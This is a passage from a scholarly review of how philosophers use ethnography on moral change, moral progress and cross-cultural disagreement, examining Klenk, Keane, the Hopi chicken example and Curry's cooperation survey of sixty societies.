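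Keane starts with conversation, which depends on many unspoken assumptions about who the other person is and what they are doing. When an expectation fails, people ask someone to explain their behavior, or try to settle who was responsible. To answer, people must put the assumptions into words, and then they can argue about them. Changing a norm also requires new descriptions of actions or kinds of people, which may come from social conflict or inconsistencies among a society's values. Unlike Zigon, Keane can explain how people change norms on purpose, by persuading others that an old description, such as one that ranks some people below others, does not apply.

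People may also change by imitating someone. Caroline Humphrey found that Mongols choose exemplars as "teachers" for their moral development. The teacher may be a living acquaintance, a distant figure or a long-dead hero. Laidlaw's discussion suggests that morals might change as people seek out new exemplars. But Joel Robbins argues that exemplars represent the values a society already cherishes most. If so, it is hard to see how they could lead anyone beyond those values.

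Robbins's own fieldwork suggests how exemplars could bring about moral change. Conversion to Pentecostal Christianity left the Urapmin of Papua New Guinea with two value systems in deep conflict. Some Urapmin exemplars embody Christian values and others traditional ones, so the community's morals may change as people turn from one kind of exemplar to the other. This explains how a new value could spread once it has arrived, but Klenk still wants to know why people pick these exemplars and how they came to cherish the values the exemplars represent.

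### Where new demands come from

Klenk makes a similar complaint about Keane, who asks where new moral demands come from but does not answer the question. If people challenge norms when it suits them, Klenk says, self-interest alone might explain the change. This problem follows from the trouble with definitions, because anthropologists who cannot separate moral norms from prudential ones will find it hard to show that a change was more than a shift in who gets what.

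One of Keane's cases provides part of an answer. As Mattingly recounts it, American feminists met in consciousness-raising groups to compare experiences that each woman had blamed on herself and had no name for. When they found that others had similar experiences, they could name the experiences and see them as instances of a general type. The women's interest in change doesn't explain why they stopped blaming themselves, because they already had that interest before.

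Mattingly thinks Keane still leaves too large a gap between brief interactions and the history of whole societies. She would fill it with the histories of particular people and families. In her own fieldwork, a mother named Marcy sat reading during her son's physical therapy while her own mother dealt with the therapist. Hospital staff saw Marcy as an uninvolved parent, but she was newly off crack cocaine, had lost custody of her five children, and was reading a Narcotics Anonymous book. She and her mother were trying to find out whether she could become able to care for the children again. The example shows people working towards a change before anyone has stated it as a public demand, although Marcy wanted to meet an existing standard of motherhood, not replace it.

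Klenk later approached these questions through history in *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions*, a 2022 survey written with O'Neill and colleagues. It reviews philosophers' accounts of radical moral change in whole groups and identifies three models of its causes. Kwame Anthony Appiah emphasises changing ideas of honour. Robert Baker focuses on dissidents who set out to alter their community's morality, and calls change without such people "drift". A third model, which philosophers have hardly developed, would borrow from studies of political revolutions and stress economic and material conditions. The philosophers agree that rational argument is never enough by itself to cause such change. In Baker's terms, Zigon's account could explain drift but not revolution.

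The survey covers philosophical literature and makes little use of ethnography. It cites Klenk's 2019 article for the claim that recent anthropologists emphasise what moralities have in common, and mentions Keane's chapter on Marxism in Vietnam as a possible source of further cases.

*Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora and colleagues 2022; journal issue 2025), which Klenk co-authored, examines technology as a cause of moral change. One case is the end of duelling in Britain. Appiah had argued that duels stopped bringing honour partly because businessmen and tradesmen took them up. Hopster and colleagues add that pistols made it possible for these men to duel, because fencing took training that few outside the aristocracy had. They acknowledge that the historian Robert Shoemaker, whose work they draw on, rejects Appiah's explanation. In Shoemaker's London data, the vast majority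 of duellists were always gentlemen, although the share of others did rise.

If the explanation is right, duelling ended largely because of concern for status, since moral arguments had long failed to stop it. Self-interest plays a different part in their discussion of meat. Someone may already think factory farming is wrong but find giving up meat too great a sacrifice, and a good substitute would make that sacrifice smaller. In such a case, self-interest explains why the change did not come sooner, and moral belief explains its direction. Klenk's question of whether self-interest alone could explain a change therefore has to be answered case by case.

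Only the plough case uses ethnographic data, and only secondhand. The economists Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn used the *Ethnographic Atlas*, which records traits of many societies, to compare places that traditionally farmed with ploughs to places that used hoes or digging sticks. Ploughing takes upper-body strength and is hard to combine with childcare. Other things being equal, plough societies today have fewer women in paid work, in parliament and among firm owners. The effects are small but robust. Nobody knows what these societies' gender norms were before the plough, so Hopster and colleagues describe a divergence between societies and hesitate to call it a revolution.

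This evidence is close to the comparative lists that Klenk criticised in 2019, because it takes traits out of their setting and counts them. But it is the right kind of evidence for a small average difference that lasts for centuries, which no ethnographer could observe by living in a village.

Keane's influence is clearer in a 2020 paper in which Klenk asks whether artefacts can embody values. To support the idea that artefacts have affordances, Klenk cites Keane's example of a torn cloth, which people on Sumba take as an insult when they receive it as a gift. He argues that an artefact is good or bad depending on the abilities it gives people, so that an assault rifle is bad because it makes killing easy. An artefact's value can therefore change with its circumstances, which would be impossible if its designer's intentions fixed that value permanently. But Keane's affordances are opportunities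 to judge, whereas Klenk's are opportunities to act, so the cloth is a good example of Keane's idea but does little to support Klenk's.

### When a change is progress

In 2019 Klenk suggested that explaining moral change would also help to explain moral progress. It can do so only after someone has decided which changes were improvements, and describing the changes does not provide the standard for deciding this. The same kind of process can also make things worse. Klenk and colleagues report that Baker counts the medical ethics of the Nazis as a moral revolution. Baker judges it a bad one because he thinks the purpose of morality is to help people cooperate and to minimise conflict. That standard also needs a defence, since a society might keep conflict low by teaching an oppressed group to accept its place. Klenk and colleagues also warn that philosophers have mostly studied revolutions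 they approve of. Hopster and colleagues leave progress out of their study.

Klenk and Sauer (2021), in *Moral Judgement and Moral Progress*, address the question directly and are pessimistic. They consider theories that measure progress by how close people come to some end-point, such as moral truth, and theories that measure it by how well morality performs its function. Their argument runs:

- **Control requirement:** On both kinds of theory, full moral progress requires people to make moral judgments that are free of morally irrelevant influences.
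- **Pervasive influence:** Such influences affect moral judgment strongly and widely.
- **No remedy:** People are unlikely to be able to remove them.
- **Conclusion:** On these theories, full moral progress is unlikely.

"Full" progress means that both beliefs and behaviour improve. Klenk and Sauer allow that life can get better without better judgment, for example if there were fewer germs in the air or if an alien attack made humans stop fighting each other. They also grant that norms have sometimes improved without such control, but think improvement is much harder without it.

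The evidence comes from experimental psychology. The claim about pervasive influence is the weak point because it relies on Klenk's meta-analysis of sacrificial dilemmas, which his 2019 article had suggested may be untypical of ethics. If they are, that counts against his later argument.

In *On the Relation between Epistemic Progress and Moral Progress*, Liberti (2025) examines the control requirement instead. She asks whether more accurate judgment is necessary and sufficient for moral progress, necessary but not sufficient, or neither. She rejects the first option because it cannot account for full progress. She finds the second promising for anyone who wants to keep the requirement and still allow for full progress. The third would remove the problem by dropping the requirement.

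A standard might also come from the things people evaluate. Judith Jarvis Thomson held that some kinds set the standard for their members, so if we know what a toaster is, we know what a good toaster would be. In *Not a Good Fix* (2025), Klenk and van de Poel argue that this view cannot explain how values change. If the kind fixes the standard, a different standard seems to require a different kind. New values can then emerge, but existing ones cannot change, and people who appear to disagree about what is good do not actually disagree.

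Their argument is about what a theory of value can explain and does not depend on fieldwork. Ethnographers could still help apply the distinction. The Urapmin acquired Christian values and kept many of their old ones, so new values seem to have emerged. To find out whether any of the old values also changed, someone would have to know in detail what the Urapmin meant by them before and after they converted.

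## Whether societies disagree fundamentally about morality

Philosophers have used ethnography to support relativism more than for any other purpose. Descriptive relativism is the factual claim that societies disagree deeply and widely about morality, more than they agree. Metaethical relativism is the view that moral truth is relative to a framework. Its defenders usually argue that it best explains the disagreement between societies.

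### The relativists' argument

Arguments from moral variety are ancient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), Sextus Empiricus concluded from people's disagreements that "there is nothing by nature good or bad". In the best-known modern version, from 1977, J. L. Mackie called the variation in moral codes "a fact of anthropology" and asked what would explain it. He argued that scientists who disagree are usually drawing different inferences from poor evidence about the same world, whereas moral codes seem to follow ways of life. For example, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. That would be odd if the codes were perceptions, most of them badly distorted, of objective values.

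Mackie concluded that there are no objective values. He thought ordinary moral judgments claim that there are, so he held that they are all in error. Relativists such as Gilbert Harman, Jesse Prinz and David Velleman draw the milder conclusion that moral judgments can be true, but only relative to a framework. Harman compared morality to motion. Whether a passenger on a train is moving depends on whether one measures from the train or from the track, and neither answer is uniquely right. On this view, moral statements can be true or false, as they seem to be, even if no moral facts hold for everyone.

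Klenk attacks only the factual premise. He knows that philosophers also question the inference to the best explanation, but he sets this aside because the argument fails without its premise. That is a sensible strategy for an article about ethnography, but it can only remove an argument for relativism. Even if every society agreed about morality, moral truth might still be relative to the framework they all happened to share.

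The relativist can also rely on a weaker claim than descriptive relativism. Nobody knows how to count whether societies disagree more than they agree, but the relativist needs only a few disagreements that no amount of information or clear thinking would remove. Moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, may be able to accept that such disagreements exist. Enoch (2009), in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism?*, found some of the arguments from disagreement easy to dismiss. He thinks others seriously challenge realism, but that disagreement itself plays a relatively minor role in them. If he is right, less depends on the ethnography than Mackie or Klenk suggests.

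Michele Moody-Adams reviewed anthropology from before the ethical turn and concluded that it is difficult, at best, to establish that a moral disagreement is fundamental. Two peoples who judge an act differently may have different beliefs about its effects, or may not see it as the same act. It is difficult for the same reasons to establish that two societies fundamentally agree.

### The Hopi and their chickens

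A standard example of fundamental moral disagreement comes from Richard Brandt's 1954 study of the Hopi. Brandt reported that the Hopi acknowledged that chickens feel pain but did not consider this a reason to avoid hurting them. The philosopher Allan Gibbard later endorsed the example because both sides accept the same fact but respond to it differently.

Klenk went back to Brandt's book and found that only a few Hopi committed or endorsed wanton cruelty. Brandt wrote that "most Hopi do feel that it is wrong to make anything suffer" unless it has done wrong, and he noted that the Hopi ascribed intentions to animals. A Hopi who hurts a chicken may therefore think he is punishing it. If so, he disagrees with a European about what chickens are capable of rather than about cruelty.

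Klenk offers this only as a possibility, and it doesn't account for the few Hopi who did approve of cruelty. Those few may disagree fundamentally with their neighbours, and a relativist can allow for frameworks shared by groups smaller than a culture. But the example no longer supports a simple contrast between the Hopi and "us". Klenk uses it to show the limits of comparative list accounts, although Brandt himself wrote the passages that correct the comparison.

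### Whether pious women prize freedom

Saba Mahmood argued that the women she studied in Cairo value a different kind of freedom from the liberal kind, and sometimes suggested that they don't value freedom at all. She wrote that the desire for freedom is "historically situated", so one cannot assume that everyone has it.

Laidlaw replied with Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative liberty, which is the absence of coercion or constraint, and positive liberty, which is the realisation of one's best or rational self. Laidlaw thinks Mahmood's criticism applies only to negative liberty. Even so, the women needed negative liberty to choose their goal, and they exercise positive liberty in working to become pious. Lay Jains do something similar in pursuing complete renunciation, a goal they admire but know they will never reach because they have families to support.

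Klenk takes this to show that freedom in something like Berlin's positive sense is always crucial. But people can exercise freedom without valuing it, just as someone can walk to the mosque every day without valuing walking. Berlin distinguished positive liberty, or self-mastery, from negative liberty, or non-interference, partly because the two can conflict. He feared that rulers who claimed to know people's true selves would coerce them in the name of freedom. If one society puts non-interference first and another puts self-mastery first, they may disagree about whether such coercion is acceptable, even though both call their priority freedom.

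The commonality is also partly built into Laidlaw's definition of ethics as reflective self-formation, since anything that meets the definition will involve reflective freedom. A society without reflective freedom would have no ethics on his definition, so it could not be a counterexample. Laidlaw still made a discovery, since he might have found no such practices outside Europe. But he grants that people's aims in forming themselves vary with history and culture, and relativists can base their argument on that variation.

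### Other people's minds

In some societies, people say that it is impossible, or at least very difficult, to know another person's thoughts and feelings. Anthropologists call this the opacity doctrine. It is awkward for philosophers who treat intention as part of all moral judgment, because people who really could not tell what others intended could hardly blame them for their intentions.

Webb Keane reads the doctrine that other minds cannot be known as a rule about speech. In his view, people who affirm it can read intentions as well as anyone, but think they should not talk about them. This fits the Urapmin, who had to overcome their reluctance to reveal inner thoughts when they converted to Christianity, because it required them to confess. Keane is convincing about what people can know. But a rule against discussing thoughts is itself a moral difference, and someone who can tell that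 an injury was an accident may still think this matters very little.

In *Small-scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) used a standardised method to measure how much intentions affect moral judgment. They studied eight small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers, pastoralists and horticulturalists, and two Western ones, one urban and one rural. The effect varied substantially, and in some cases intentions played no role. According to Medical Xpress (2016), the two Western societies gave intentions and circumstances more weight than the others did. Hugo Mercier noted in *Cultural variation in the mitigation of moral judgments* that the Yasawa of Fiji judged a series of wrongs equally harshly whether or not they were intentional. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the Western pattern may be a fairly recent product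 of culture.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber objected, in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, that the work had serious theoretical and methodological weaknesses. Research in Madagascar suggests one way such results could mislead. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that Malagasy people expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related, and that the whole community has to repair the damage. Intention seems not to matter here, yet the same people understand its role well when they reason about other wrongs, and even about incest. Astuti and Bloch think the Malagasy are considering both who is to blame and the more troubling question of what incest would mean for society. If the Yasawa also had both questions in mind, their answers are weaker evidence of how they judge blame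 than they seem.

The difference may also be one of degree. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021) points out that people everywhere judge only by actions and outcomes in some contexts. A Western example might be a parking fine. Still, if two societies agree that a man took a bag by mistake, but only one blames him as much as a thief, they may disagree fundamentally. This is a better candidate than the chicken case, because the researchers gave everyone the same facts.

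### Cooperation in sixty societies

Klenk sees "striking similarities" between cultures, but grants that nobody can settle whether descriptive relativism is true by examining cultures one at a time. He recommends Oliver Curry's quantitative work. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) argue that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, meaning situations in which everyone involved can gain. They predict that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession. Bravery and deference are on the list because rivals who can see who is stronger can settle a dispute without a damaging fight.

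To test this, they took 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from an archive of ethnographies covering 60 societies, which its compilers had chosen to be representative. Two of them, and then a coder who did not know the hypothesis, recorded whether the paragraphs presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. The paragraphs presented the behaviour as good in 961 of the 962 observations. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft as a sign of dominance.

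The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the coding rules made approval easy to find. Merely mentioning "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval, and "brave" is already a word of praise. The coders did not systematically record indifference, although Curry and colleagues say they would have noticed it and saw none. The archive also has gaps. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of belief in supernatural punishment, lists missing data and unrepresentative sampling among the biases of such databases. Curry and colleagues did find more of the values in societies with more paragraphs, which suggests that they undercounted the values.

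The survey's omissions are a bigger problem for anyone using it against relativism. The Hopi were one of the 60 societies, but none of the seven categories covers cruelty to animals, so the survey could not have detected the disagreement Brandt reported. In a published comment, the psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people also moralise sex and the treatment of the dead. Curry and colleagues replied that many sexual rules may turn out to concern cooperation, as when people condemn adultery because it breaks an agreement. Even if that is true, societies can disagree about which agreements to make.

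Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the survey to 256 societies by using a program to count words from a dictionary for each value. They found only small differences between regions. The program agreed with the earlier hand coding about 80% of the time on whether a paragraph contained a value, but it produced many false positives. For example, it marked 579 paragraphs as showing family values, only 110 of which were among the 138 that the human coders had marked. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each value appeared.

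| Value | 60 societies, coded by hand | Same 60, by computer | 196 others, by computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78 | 88 | 78 |
| Group | 73 | 95 | 88 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 69 |
| Bravery (the computer count adds generosity) | 53 | 92 | 78 |
| Deference | 58 | 92 | 81 |
| Fairness | 15 | 58 | 43 |
| Property | 90 | 85 | 76 |

Counting words also doesn't show whether a society holds a value or rejects it. Alfano and colleagues read some of the paragraphs the program had picked out and found apparent counterexamples. According to one ethnographer, the !Kung of southern Africa "attach no value to fighting", and their heroes are healers. One ethnographer reported that the Navajo must repay every debt, and another that they have no idea of a moral obligation to reciprocate. Alfano and colleagues think the counterexamples arise because values compete. That is plausible for admired theft,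 where courage outweighs property, but it is not obvious what outweighs bravery among the !Kung.

### The same values in a different order

Curry told Quartz that "Everyone everywhere shares a common moral code," but the claim in the paper is more qualified. Curry and colleagues could record only whether a value was present, not how strongly people held it or what they did when values conflicted. They had the impression that societies ranked the values differently. Some put family before group and others did the reverse. The duty of revenge was overwhelming in one society, while group solidarity took priority over it in another.

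Societies that agree cooperation is good can therefore still disagree deeply. The philosopher David Wong gives an example in his comment on the study. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, whereas the later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow righteousness, not his father, when the two conflict. Both valued family and justice, and more facts about the theft would not settle their disagreement. Wong doubts that every such conflict has a single correct answer. He thinks the most defensible conclusion may be pluralism, a position between extreme relativism and strict universalism.

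Curry and colleagues expect rankings to depend on circumstances, so that people who cooperate mostly with kin will put kin first. If so, some differences might not be fundamental, because each society would be doing what works best in its circumstances. But this is close to Mackie's point that moral codes follow ways of life. To remove the disagreement, one would have to show that people accept promoting cooperation as their own standard for settling conflicts, and a theory about the function of morality doesn't show that.

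Societies can also share a rule and disagree about whom it protects. The instructions for coding property counted a rule against stealing "from your group at least" as respect for property. One of Alfano's sources reports that the Bedouin take pride in stealing an enemy's cattle. The Bedouin and their enemies presumably both condemn theft from their own group, so both count as respecting property, but they disagree about the raid. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, found that people condemn a wrong less severely if it happened far away or long ago, or if an authority approved of it. This is a similarity between societies, but it also means their shared rules may do little to settle disputes between them.

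### Disagreements about words

In *Moral realism, disagreement, and conceptual ethics*, Klenk (2021; journal issue 2024) uses Curry's theory to defend moral realism from a different argument. It goes back to R. M. Hare's story of a missionary who calls gentle people "good" and cannibals who use their word for "good" of people who collect scalps. In Folke Tersman's version, the following claims cannot all be true:

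1. Moral judgments express beliefs, which are true or false.
2. People who apply a moral term by such different rules mean different things by it.
3. People who mean different things by a term do not disagree when they use it.
4. The missionary and the cannibals disagree.

Non-cognitivists reject claim 1. They think moral judgments express attitudes or plans, and these can clash. Realists normally accept claim 1, so they need another response.

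Klenk rejects claim 3. He draws on the philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell, who argue that people often dispute how to use a word because of its practical consequences. If everyone wants to ban torture, it matters a great deal whether a practice counts as torture. Drawing on Curry's theory, Klenk adds that people in these disputes usually share the goal of mutually beneficial cooperation and disagree about which use of the word will serve it. They can argue fiercely, as climbers might about whether to wear crampons on a snowy slope. The sense of opposition is therefore real even if they mean different things, and it does not show that moral judgments express attitudes instead of beliefs.

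The defence depends on why people disagree about the word. Two people who agree that calling a practice torture will get it banned may still have a moral disagreement about whether it should be banned. If they want the same result but disagree about whether the word will bring it about, their disagreement is factual. Klenk expects most of these disagreements to be factual because people share the goal of cooperating.

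But people who want to cooperate can still disagree about the terms, such as who should get what. In another comment on Curry's study, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The player who did more thought it fairer to split the earnings in proportion to work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer. Hare's example is even harder for Klenk, because the missionary and the cannibals have no obvious joint project. Klenk makes an exception for people who see no prospect of mutual benefit, and many of the societies that relativists compare may be in that position.

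Klenk claims only that some apparent moral disagreements may be of this kind, although he believes that most or all are, and he admits that a moral disagreement may remain underneath. He is less careful with the evidence. He lists six of Curry's seven categories and omits property, the category in which the exception occurred. He calls it a historical fact that philosophers have overestimated the extent and depth of moral disagreement, but the cases in his 2019 article do not establish this.

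The defence also does little against relativism. Klenk accepts claim 2 for the sake of argument. But if the missionary and the cannibals mean different things by "good", each may be speaking truly in their own language, which a metaethical relativist could readily accept.

Klenk proposes that philosophers test his hypothesis on cases from recent anthropology, checking whether the parties share values and whether one can interpret their quarrel as a dispute about word usage. The parties need not see it that way, so the hypothesis is hard to refute with anything they say. The case of the stolen sheep in the *Analects* is a useful test because the dispute really is about a word. A governor calls a man upright for testifying that his father stole a sheep, and Confucius answers that among his own people the upright cover up for their fathers. They seem to agree about what such praise encourages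 but disagree about whether sons should do it, so agreeing on how to use "upright" would not remove the moral disagreement.
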